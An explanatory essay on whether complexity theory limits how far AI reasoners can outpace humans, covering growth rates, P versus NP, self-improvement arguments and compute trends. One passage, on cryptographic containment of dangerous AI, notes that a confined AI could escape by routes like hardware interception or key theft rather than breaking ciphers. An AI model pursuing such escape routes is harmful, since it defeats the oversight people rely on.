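# Can AI systems solve problems that are out of reach for human reasoners, and how large can the gap be?

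## What does it mean that one reasoner can solve a problem and another cannot?

Every reasoner, whether a person, a team or an AI system, has limited time, computing power and memory, and those limits determine which problems it can solve. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that covers these limits, studies how fast the work grows as problems get larger. People who study advanced AI have borrowed its ideas to ask whether AI systems can solve problems that people in practice cannot, and how much larger or harder those problems could be. Some writers hold that the mathematics of hard problems keeps any such difference small, and others reject the inference. Both groups use the same few concepts, most of which have exact definitions.

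### Problems, instances and budgets

Computer scientists use the word "problem" for a general question with blanks in it, rather than for one particular thing to sort out as in ordinary speech. They call each way of filling the blanks an instance. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, which gives some cities and the distance between each pair and asks for the shortest round trip that visits them all. The book's sample instance has four cities and only three different round trips, of lengths 27, 28 and 29, so a person can solve it in a minute. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion round trips, too many to list by hand.

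The size n of a problem instance is formally the number of symbols needed to write it down, though people usually count something more convenient, such as the number of cities in the travelling salesman problem. An algorithm is a step-by-step method, and its running time T(n) is the largest number of steps it needs on any instance of size n. Garey and Johnson say an algorithm solves a problem only if it is guaranteed to produce a correct answer on every instance. By that standard, a program that plans excellent delivery routes without guaranteeing the shortest route every time has not solved the travelling salesman problem. For comparing two reasoners, it is more useful to ask which instances each can solve.

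Whether a reasoner can solve an instance of a problem depends on its budget, meaning the time, computing power and memory it can use on that instance. If the budget allows B steps, and the reasoner needs at most T(n) steps to solve any instance of size n, then the largest size it can be sure of solving is the largest n for which T(n) ≤ B.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes three limits on human reasoners: a lifetime holds well under a million hours of experience, each person thinks with a single brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of that brain into another one. Machines need not share any of these limits. For plain arithmetic, Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, put a person with pencil and paper at one addition of ten-digit numbers every five seconds, and a fast computer of the day at 200 million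 a second. At these rates, a person working for a million hours without a break would do 720 million additions, and the computer would do the same number in less than four seconds.

### When slower becomes never

If one reasoner solves a problem in an hour and another takes a week, they have an efficiency gap, which is a difference in the time or other resources they need. A solubility gap is a difference in which problems they can solve at all with the resources each has. An efficiency gap becomes a solubility gap when the time available is enough for only the faster reasoner.

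Knuth gives the example of factoring 2^128 + 1, a 39-digit number with two prime factors. A computer that tried a million possible divisors every second would take about 2,000 years to reach the smaller factor. In 1970 the mathematicians Morrison and Brillhart found both in about an hour and a half of computer time, using a much cleverer method. For a reasoner with unlimited time, the only difference is that the second method is about ten million times faster, but within a human lifetime it is the only one of the two that can find the factors.

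Most real deadlines are far shorter than a lifetime. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientists Lipton and Regan on weather forecasting, where a forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes a week to compute. The essay also points out that a patient person could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, one step at a time, but only with unlimited time and paper. People sometimes overlook this condition and conclude that a human could understand anything an AI could. With billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation too, but no ant has ever had those resources.

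So a solubility gap always depends on a particular budget and a particular range of instances. Both reasoners succeed on easy instances, and both fail on hard enough ones. Some problems are too hard for any reasoner to solve in every instance. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Knuth describes a problem that looks milder, which is deciding whether simple logical statements about whole numbers are true. Meyer and Stockmeyer proved that any circuit able to judge every such statement of up to 617 symbols needs at least 10^125 components, more than the number of protons and neutrons in the known universe. No amount of intelligence can overcome that limit, although one reasoner may still be able to judge many more of the individual statements than another.

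### A million times the budget

Suppose two reasoners use the same method, which takes T(n) steps on an instance of size n, and one of them can carry out a million times as many steps as the other. If the reasoner with fewer steps can just manage size n, the other can just manage a size m for which T(m) is a million times T(n). How much larger m is than n depends on how quickly T grows.

| Running time | Largest instance with a million times the budget | If the budget rises from a thousand steps to a billion |
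|---|---|---|
| T = n | 1,000,000 times larger | from 1,000 to 1,000,000,000 |
| T = n^2 | 1,000 times larger | from 31 to about 31,600 |
| T = n^3 | 100 times larger | from 10 to 1,000 |
| T = 2^n | about 20 units larger | from about 10 to about 30 |

Adelphi University's teaching page *Growth Rates* covers the same millionfold jump for n, n^2 and 2^n, as the step from a microsecond of computing to a full second. The row for n^3 follows from the same arithmetic. The last row differs so much because, when T = 2^n, each extra unit of size doubles the work. A million is about 2^20, so a millionfold advantage allows only about 20 extra units of size.

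A millionfold difference in speed is plausible, since Knuth found one between a person with a pencil and a medium-speed computer of 1976. The fast computer was a thousand times faster still, which on a 2^n problem raises the largest solvable n by another ten.

Whether 20 units is a lot depends on the starting point and on how steep the exponential is. Going from 10 to 30 triples the size of the instance, while going from 1,000 to 1,020 increases it by only 2%. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps. The last row of the table therefore describes a real problem. For Subset Sum (do some of the numbers on this list add up to a given total?), the best algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so a million times as many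 steps adds 40 units. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) mentions the unusual case of an exponential as shallow as 1.00000001^n steps, where the same increase would add more than a billion units.

### Easy, hard and harder

Unusual cases aside, theorists mainly distinguish between polynomial running times, such as n^2 or n^3, and exponential ones, such as 2^n. Garey and Johnson calculated that, at a million steps per second, an n^3 algorithm solves an instance of size 60 in about a fifth of a second, while a 2^n algorithm takes 366 centuries. For small instances the order can reverse, and a 2^n algorithm is faster than an n^5 one up to size 20. Theorists use distinctions like this to sort problems into complexity classes.

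P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Finding the quickest route from one place to another is in P, which is why a phone can do it. Knuth described a grid of 121 junctions with about 10^24 possible paths from corner to corner, and said that a person using a simple systematic method can find the shortest by hand in under half an hour.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. A jigsaw puzzle may take a month, but anyone can see at a glance that it is finished. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is still an open question, known as P versus NP. Nearly all theorists expect the answer to be no.

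NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups, and there are far too many to try. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, in the sense that a fast general method for any of them would give a fast method for all. The travelling salesman problem is also NP-complete when posed as a yes-or-no question ("is there a tour shorter than 500 miles?"). A small change can separate a problem in P from an NP-complete one. When Knuth required the path across the grid to pass through all 121 junctions exactly once, a problem that had taken half an hour by hand took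 several minutes of computer time, and he knew of no larger network for which anyone had solved the problem exactly.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Board games are a familiar example when the board can be any size, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions Go. Proving that Black can force a win means accounting for every reply White might make, then every reply after that, until the end of the game. There is usually no short proof that someone else could check, as they could check a finished jigsaw. Theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved this either.

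### Worst cases and good-enough answers

All of these classes describe worst-case hardness and require an exactly correct answer. Both conditions matter when we ask what a reasoner can solve in practice.

Finding the right key on a ring of 20 takes 20 tries in the worst case and ten or eleven on average, but the difference between the worst case and the average can be enormous. A worst-case running time of 2^n means only that at least one instance of size n takes that long, and Garey and Johnson point out that most instances might take far less. Their best example is the simplex algorithm, which companies use for planning problems such as how much of each product a factory should make. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but it has an impressive record of running quickly in practice. In 1979 they considered such algorithms rare. Some problems seem to be hard even on typical instances,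 and modern cryptography relies on them.

Accepting an approximate answer can help just as much. A courier with 40 parcels wants a short route but is unlikely to care whether it is the shortest. Knuth reported that an algorithm could quickly find a route guaranteed to be at most 50 per cent longer than the best one, as long as a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct road. Two reasoners who are equally unable to solve the exact problem might therefore differ greatly in their ability to solve the approximate one.

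### What widens a gap, and a gap over whom

One reasoner can pull ahead of another in three ways. The first is more computing, which raises B and leaves T alone, as in the table. The second is a better algorithm, which lowers T. In 1952 mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, set a computer to find a matching partner for one ten-by-ten grid of digits, filling in the partner cell by cell. They shut it off after many hours, when several hundred years of calculation remained. Later that decade Parker had the idea of first finding every way to place a single digit and then fitting those placements together. His program finished in under a minute on a slow machine. Knuth estimated that the idea made the search about 100 billion times faster, far more than the thousand-fold gain in computer speed over the 15 years before he wrote.

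The remaining way one reasoner can outdo another is by having better heuristics, which are methods that usually find good answers but don't guarantee them, like driving to the nearest remaining address on the list. Heuristics exploit patterns in the instances that actually turn up, so an advantage in them does not show up in worst-case theory. Humans sometimes have this advantage over machines. In Aaronson's example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. The standard logic-solving programs of 2011, given the same fact as a long formula, tried one arrangement after another and would have taken an exponential number of steps.

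The gap also depends on whether the machine is compared with an unaided human, a human with tools or a whole research field. An unaided human has pen and paper at most. Aaronson asks why even these should be allowed if a computer is not, and is unsure how much the human mind can compute without either. A human with tools is a person or team with computers, software, libraries and possibly AI. They can use much of the same computing power as the machine, so any gap over them needs separate evidence. A research field has thousands of people and decades of time. Griffiths argues that people get past the limits of one brain and one life through division of labour, teaching and writing. The extra raw computing helps little on the problems whose difficulty grows fastest, since ten thousand people who split a 2^n search perfectly could handle an n only about 13 larger than one person could in the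 same time. A field mostly contributes ideas like Parker's. It is the most demanding of the three comparisons and also the hardest to measure, because we may not know whether four people or a thousand worked on a problem that stayed open for 50 years.

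## Does complexity theory hold humans and machines to the same limits?

If the computation needed to solve a problem doubles with every extra unit of size, a million times as much computation raises the largest solvable size by only about 20 units. Several writers have concluded from results like this that AI systems cannot get far ahead of people, however fast or clever the systems become. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about what it implies for a particular human and a particular AI system.

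### Limits that cleverness cannot remove

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, gives the most general version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He points out that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because the word has no agreed technical meaning, whereas hardness has one. A statement that a problem is hard covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, and holds for any machine that works on the same principles as today's computers. If no algorithm solves a problem efficiently, a superintelligent machine cannot do so either.

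Cryptographers already design ciphers so that anyone without the key must solve a hard problem to read the message. Adams would like people who worry about dangerous AI to build obstacles for it in the same way. Even if nobody does, he expects hard problems to hinder it, because they turn up so often in ordinary work. One of his examples is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit, which is NP-complete. He admits that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but he thinks the chance that they are equal is tiny.

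In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that some running times grow too fast for even exponential growth in computing power to keep up. Suppose an AI's computing power grew tenfold every year, and it solved the travelling salesman problem by trying every round trip. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the number of round trips by 20, so solving the larger problem in the same time would take about 16 months of growth. At 100 cities, adding one more would take two years. No amount of growth would let the AI decide, for every program, whether the program eventually halts.

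Walsh anticipated the objection that complexity theory is largely about worst cases while AI is largely about heuristics. He answered that heuristics have limits too, and that there will be whole classes of problems for which even a superhuman intelligence cannot find good approximate solutions, but he gave no example. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, a narrower conclusion than his title might suggest.

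In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, considered what the limits of computation mean for jobs. He observed that a smart watch can add numbers billions of times faster than a person, yet NASA now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it employed human "computers" in the 1960s. Each increase in computing power makes new problems worth attempting, and someone has to work out how to attempt them. Since theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, he concluded that people who work on such problems need not fear running out of work, at least for now.

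A 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann supports this view better than Myhrvold did. As Aaronson describes it, Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string of symbols takes about 2^n steps. For n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished. Gödel saw that a method taking only about n or n^2 steps would let machines take over the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions. Theorists have since shown that the problem is NP-complete, so if P and NP differ, no machine can quickly find every short proof.

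### Naam's arithmetic

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a smarter one until, within days or even minutes, the latest is far beyond human understanding. He compared designing minds to simulating molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but exact simulation is still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take about N^2 steps for a system of size N.

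Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of that mind's intelligence. In the original post, which the writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2. If the AI can handle a difficulty of 2, the best mind it can design has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70 per cent of its own.

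This cannot be right as it stands, because by the same formula a team at level 1 could design only a mind of level 1, and so could never have built the AI in the example. Branwen's simpler objection is that an AI could always "design" a mind as good as itself by making a copy.

Naam later updated the post so that the AI designs a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a further 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking. These figures follow if each multiplier is the square root of the one before. The first AI was 2 times as intelligent as its makers, so the next multipliers are about 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. Relative to the makers, intelligence rises from 2 to 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approaches 4 without passing it. The limit is 4 because the later multipliers are 2 raised to the powers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These exponents add up to 1, so all the later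 gains together only double the first AI's intelligence.

In a follow-up post, Naam presented curves that one of his readers had drawn for other assumptions. The improvements levelled off under almost every assumption in which difficulty rose faster than intelligence. But improvements can add up without limit even when each is smaller than the last. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to Walsh, gives the example of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which has no upper limit, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Neither Naam nor Yampolskiy had measurements to show whether AI research resembles a sum with a limit or one without. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, leaves open whether self-improvement would explode, merely speed up progress by some multiple, or soon fizzle out.

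Naam gave one real example, Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then help design the next ones, and there has been no takeoff. This is decent evidence that such a loop can run at a steady pace. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the engineers' tools improved from one round to the next but their brains did not.

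Even if Naam is right about all of this, his final AI is still four times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first one, though it is unclear exactly what that means. His model therefore limits the gap but does not make it small. The novelist William Hertling drew a similar distinction in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He agreed that there would be no hard takeoff, and added that an AI that tried 1,000 improvements one after another, at 12 hours each, would need 1.4 years for a single round. He still expected AI to end up far ahead, because people can copy the best program onto every machine able to run it, as they have done with chess programs. Naam also thought that digital minds at or above the human level would be "a big deal".

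### The argument as a list of premises

Adams, Walsh, Myhrvold and Naam were each arguing for something different, and none of them set out every step. Branwen filled in the gaps, working mainly from Naam and Myhrvold. In shortened form, the reconstruction goes like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes. Examples are the travelling salesman problem, training neural networks, proving theorems and playing Go.
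2. A task in a hard class can be solved only at small sizes.
3. If a task can be solved only at small sizes, the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
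7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI will make little difference.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. Premises 4 and 5 are about what a gap would lead to. Whether a large gap is possible depends on the first three premises.

**Are most tasks in hard classes?** Branwen lists training neural networks among the hard tasks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem that Blum and Rivest published in 1992 about a tiny network with two hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any setting of the network's weights correctly sorts all the examples in a given list into two groups is NP-complete. Yet AI companies routinely train networks with billions of weights.

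The theorem is correct, but it is about a method that must give the right answer for every possible list of examples, including those designed to be as difficult as possible. A company that trains a network on photographs or text is satisfied if the network gets most of them right. So premise 1 depends on what "task" means. Solving the general problem exactly is in a hard class, but hardly anyone needs to do that. The theorem does not show that it is hard to find good answers to the instances that come up in practice. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm of the ordinary kind solves every instance of such a problem, but someone may still solve a particular instance by spotting a regularity in it.

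This refutes premise 1 as a claim about what agents need to do. The theorem is still a reason for caution because, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* notes, the existence of good weights is no reason to expect that a training method will find them with realistic resources. Training often does find them, but this is an empirical discovery about real data and real networks that nobody could have deduced from the theory.

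Other objections only weaken premise 1. Branwen observes that agents can often change a problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow white lines or barcodes on the floor. The original navigation problem is still just as hard, but the robot can move the goods without solving it. How often such a substitute is available will vary by job.

Premise 1 holds up best for encryption. Cryptographers pick keys at random from problems whose typical instances seem to be hard, and a nearly correct key is useless. The discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post that otherwise mostly dismisses complexity arguments, includes a prediction that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers. Adams therefore chose his model well. But much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring, and Aaronson notes strong evidence that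 factoring is not NP-complete. Its security therefore depends on a separate guess about one problem, without support from the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, which are either all efficiently solvable or all not. Such guesses can be wrong, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

An AI confined in this way may also be able to escape without breaking the cipher. Branwen cites Edward Snowden's leaks, which revealed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, tapped fibre-optic cables, and obtained private keys by theft or legal orders. None of these methods required solving a hard mathematical problem. Branwen thinks the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

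Premise 2, that hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, is false as a general rule. People have exactly solved a travelling salesman instance with 85,900 cities, and they could not have done so by carrying out 2^85,900 steps, a number with more than 25,000 digits. Naam's own example of protein folding is also weaker now, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins with great success. The premise remains plausible for problems whose typical instances are hard, such as breaking a good cipher.

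**Does the best agent solve only slightly larger instances?** Premise 3 is the crucial one because it turns a limit on what any solver can do into a limit on how much two solvers can differ. The first does not generally imply the second. For example, neither a person nor a crane can lift a mountain, but the crane can lift far more.

Premise 3 does hold in one case, when both reasoners use the same method and the work grows exponentially. Branwen's objection to the premise is that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Careful programming and specialised chips can make the same algorithm run thousands of times faster. A thousandfold speed-up makes the largest soluble instance of an n^2 problem about 32 times larger, but adds only ten units to that of a 2^n problem. The objection therefore weakens premise 3 a great deal for quadratic problems but very little for exponential ones.

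The premise does not hold in general because reasoners can use different methods. Aaronson gives rough running times for two ways of factoring a number with n digits. Trying every possible divisor takes about 2^n steps, while the number field sieve, the fastest method known when he wrote, takes about 2^(n^(1/3)). Theorists class both as inefficient, but making the number eight times as long multiplies the first exponent by eight and only doubles the second. Two reasoners could therefore both use methods that theorists call inefficient, and one could still factor much longer numbers than the other.

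*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, gives a similar account of progress in AI. Adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and the breakthroughs have come from making the search more efficient. Engineering works the same way. Trying out processor designs at random would never produce one that worked, yet engineers design working processors regularly. Assuming that no better method exists is also risky. Theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard NP-complete logic problem needs exponential time to solve. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that an AI system refuted the hypothesis in 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

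### The same obstacle for people

An argument from complexity could favour humans only if people found some of the hard problems easier than computers do. Aaronson saw excellent reasons to think that people cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Anyone who could do so could also factor enormous numbers, because factoring is in NP, and people are worse at factoring than computers are. He explains that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that experience suggests it is at least as hard for people as for computers.

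*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson as writing that P versus NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P and NP differ, all ordinary digital computation faces a limit, and human brains plausibly face it too. To defeat humanity, machines would only need heuristics that were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution. Those heuristics could be imperfect too, and would not have to solve every NP problem quickly.

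This refutes the mathematical part of Myhrvold's case. In his blog post *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson called it a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding" to think that computers can never replace mathematicians if P and NP differ. A difference between P and NP suggests only that machines that overtake mathematicians will lack a general-purpose method of discovery, as mathematicians do now. Gödel's problem of finding short proofs is hard for people and machines alike, and people have been proving theorems for thousands of years without a general solution to it. Branwen adds that Myhrvold's own examples count against him. Go on a board of any size is, in theory, at least as hard as the problems he expected to keep people employed, and machines play it far better than people do.

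Myhrvold's economic point, that faster computers create new work for people, does not depend on whether P equals NP.

Aaronson considered two ways people might have an advantage. First, perhaps no efficient program can recognise a great poem, in which case writing one would not be an NP problem and complexity theorists' usual comparisons would not apply to it. Second, people might be quicker on special instances with a deeper structure, such as the search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought anyone who relied on the second possibility should explain what the deeper patterns are and why no efficient program could ever detect them. Since he wrote this in 2011, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

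The argument from hard problems also doesn't cover the easy ones, those in P. Aaronson doubts that people can efficiently solve even all of these. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, but the fast methods are sophisticated, and a person using them with pencil and paper would need a very long time to test a number with hundreds of digits. A computer can do it in moments. So the solubility gap between an unaided human and a machine can be large even on problems that are easy for the machine.

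### Doing the computer's work by hand

According to another argument, there could never be a solubility gap. It starts from the Church–Turing thesis. As Yampolskiy states it, a person can compute a function on the natural numbers if and only if some Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape for memory. Any program that runs on a real computer could also run on a Turing machine, and this is the formal basis for the idea that a person could work through the program by hand and so match whatever an AI can do or think.

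Nobody has the unlimited time and paper this requires, and even somebody who did might not understand the result. Branwen makes this point with an ant that studies human civilisation using galaxies of notebooks. If it succeeded, the understanding would be in the notebooks and not in the ant, and it is unclear who could have set the ant up to use them well. Likewise, a person who worked through a chess program by hand would produce excellent moves without knowing why they were good.

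A thought experiment in Aaronson shows why comparing reasoners by what they could compute with unlimited resources isn't useful. Imagine a table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits, far more than two people would exchange before each was convinced that the other was conscious, and gives a sensible next reply for each. A program could pass any test that consisted of talking to it by looking up its replies in the table. The table is finite, so the program could exist in principle, but the table is much too large to fit in the observable universe. By the standard of the universality argument, this program is the equal of any human or AI in conversation. To say anything useful about how two reasoners differ, we have to ask how much time and memory each would need.

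### Real limits that predict little

Yampolskiy had once made much the same argument as Walsh, but he revised it in his reply. He still accepted that some problems have no general solution, but argued that a machine does not have to solve those to count as superintelligent, and that there are soluble problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggested that machines could avoid the limits of complexity by switching to quantum computers or to some undiscovered kind of computing. This suggestion is less convincing, because Aaronson wrote in 2011 that nobody knew how to turn NP-complete problems into ones that a quantum computer solves efficiently, and an undiscovered kind of computing is speculative.

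Walsh and Yampolskiy disagreed less about the ultimate limits of intelligence than the titles of their papers suggest. Walsh saw no reason to think either that human intelligence is near the limit or that the limit must be far above it. Yampolskiy thought the limits might be too distant to matter in practice.

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" to mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. They say that even this system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit on it.

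| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing travels faster than light. Erasing information costs energy, and physics also caps the speed of computation and the information that fits in a given space. |
| Real time | Some experiments are too complex to simulate precisely, such as those on living organisms or economies, and they take as long as they take. |
| Physical manipulation | Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some imaginable arrangements of matter are impossible. |
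| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Hard problems are hard for advanced AI too, though the limits often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well with much less computing. |
| Logic | Some problems have no algorithm that solves them, and some questions have no provable answer. |

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to use this list to predict concrete abilities, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. In the case of complexity, this is because a theorem about a hard problem would rule out a cure for ageing only if every route to a cure required an exact solution to a hard instance of that problem, and the report does not establish such a link. Genewein and colleagues do think AI is unlikely to level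 off at or near human intelligence, at least if many AI systems work together.

Complexity theory can still settle some particular cases. Suppose that typical instances of a problem are hard, that only an exact answer is useful, and that neither reasoner has a better method than the other. The gap then depends only on how much computation each can do. In other cases, the theory establishes that no reasoner is omnipotent, but the gap between two reasoners has to be measured. Branwen thinks that working out an AI's limits from its computing resources requires a much more detailed analysis. It would have to show how much the AI's abilities improve with better algorithms and more data, how well those abilities carry over to a range of real tasks, and what additional resources the AI could obtain.

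## How much do speed, memory and numbers add?

An AI system can apply more resources to a problem than a person can, because it computes faster, holds more in memory or runs as many copies at once. Engineers can measure each of these advantages, and some are enormous. But a machine that is a million times faster than a person at one task may be only 30 times faster at another.

### Brains and computers in figures

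| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of signals | up to about 120 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Rate of basic steps | a few hundred firings a second for a busy neuron | billions of clock cycles a second |
| Working memory | about four items | about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in several commercial language models |
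| Reading | about 240 words a minute | several books in seconds |
| Output | about 150 words a minute in speech | about 4,500 words a minute, at 100 tokens a second |
| Passing on knowledge | years of teaching | an exact copy of everything learned |
| Instances | one | as many as the hardware can run |

Griffiths gives the speaking rate, and Genewein and colleagues give the machine's reading rate. The others are round numbers in common use.

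A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres, so signals can cross a large data centre faster than they cross a brain.

Machines don't necessarily think a million times faster than people, because a brain has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time. Estimates of its total computing power run from about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, does about 10^15, which is within that range. The rate of output is a better guide to the speed of reasoning, and by that measure the machine is 30 times faster. If its words were as useful as a person's, it would do a working year of thinking in about eight days. That is a big assumption, since people do much of their thinking without words and models write many words that lead nowhere.

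Extra memory can improve the solutions themselves. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which computers can solve from any position in at most 20 moves, using heavy computation and very large tables. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet and memorising at most a few hundred sequences. Machines can also learn from much more text than a person can. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculated that a person would need over 5,000 years to speak that many words without a break.

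Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow as computing power grows:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- larger working memory
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- exact copying
- direct sharing of what each copy learns

People gain from faster computers too, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to gain more. They also cite a possible drawback from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People communicate so slowly that they have to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in everything might never need such abstractions and so never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to supply some of them, though perhaps not enough.

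### Ten times as much computing every year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. This measure combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently AI developers use it. They multiply three annual growth rates:

- Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar.
- Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it.
- Better algorithms reach the same AI performance with about a third of the computing.

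The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10. The figure for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computing it took to match a famous 2012 network.

Ten more years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. But spending would have to rise about 9,500-fold, which is hard to believe. By Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate, the cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall by a factor of four each year if spending stopped growing, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They add that more advanced systems might need much more computing per task, which would cancel part of the gain.

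On a problem that takes 2^n steps, a year of tenfold growth raises the largest solvable n by only about 3.3, and ten years raise it by 33. The real gain would be smaller, because part of that growth comes from better algorithms for building and running AI models, which don't speed up a program that factors numbers, for example. Without the algorithmic improvement, growth is 3.75-fold a year, which raises n by less than 2.

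### Why copies help some work more than other work

If 1,000 copies of an AI system look for the right key among a million, each copy can try 1,000 keys, and the search is 1,000 times faster. The copies don't need to communicate until one of them finds the key. A long chain of reasoning can't be split up this way when each step needs the result of the step before.

In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed a puzzle that relied on this difference. The solver had to square a number, divide the result by a fixed number of 2,048 bits (binary digits), keep the remainder, square that, and continue for about 80 trillion rounds. Nobody knows how to split the chain between machines without first factoring the fixed number, so even a million extra computers would hardly help. Rivest expected the puzzle to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running one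 core of an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. Another team took about two months, using a chip configured for squaring.

Most work is a mixture. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up from N copies when a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, 1,000 copies finish 9.9 times sooner and a million copies finish 10 times sooner.

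Copies can still make long reasoning more reliable. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will get a whole 100-step argument right only 37 per cent of the time. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent. Someone then has to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy for the factors of a number and hard for a business plan. The calculation also assumes that the copies' mistakes are independent, but copies of one model often make the same ones.

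### Fifty physics calculations

One measurement of AI's efficiency advantage over experts comes from theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. Most contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem is to find the width of the main disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow. A world expert without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem.

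OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked without human hints but could search the web and write programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts checked again, they found the errors in their own solutions. The 50 attempts cost $116.28 in total, or $2.33 each. If a physicist's working day costs $400, one day costs about 170 times as much as one attempt. The gap in time may be much smaller, since the agents had up to eight hours for most problems.

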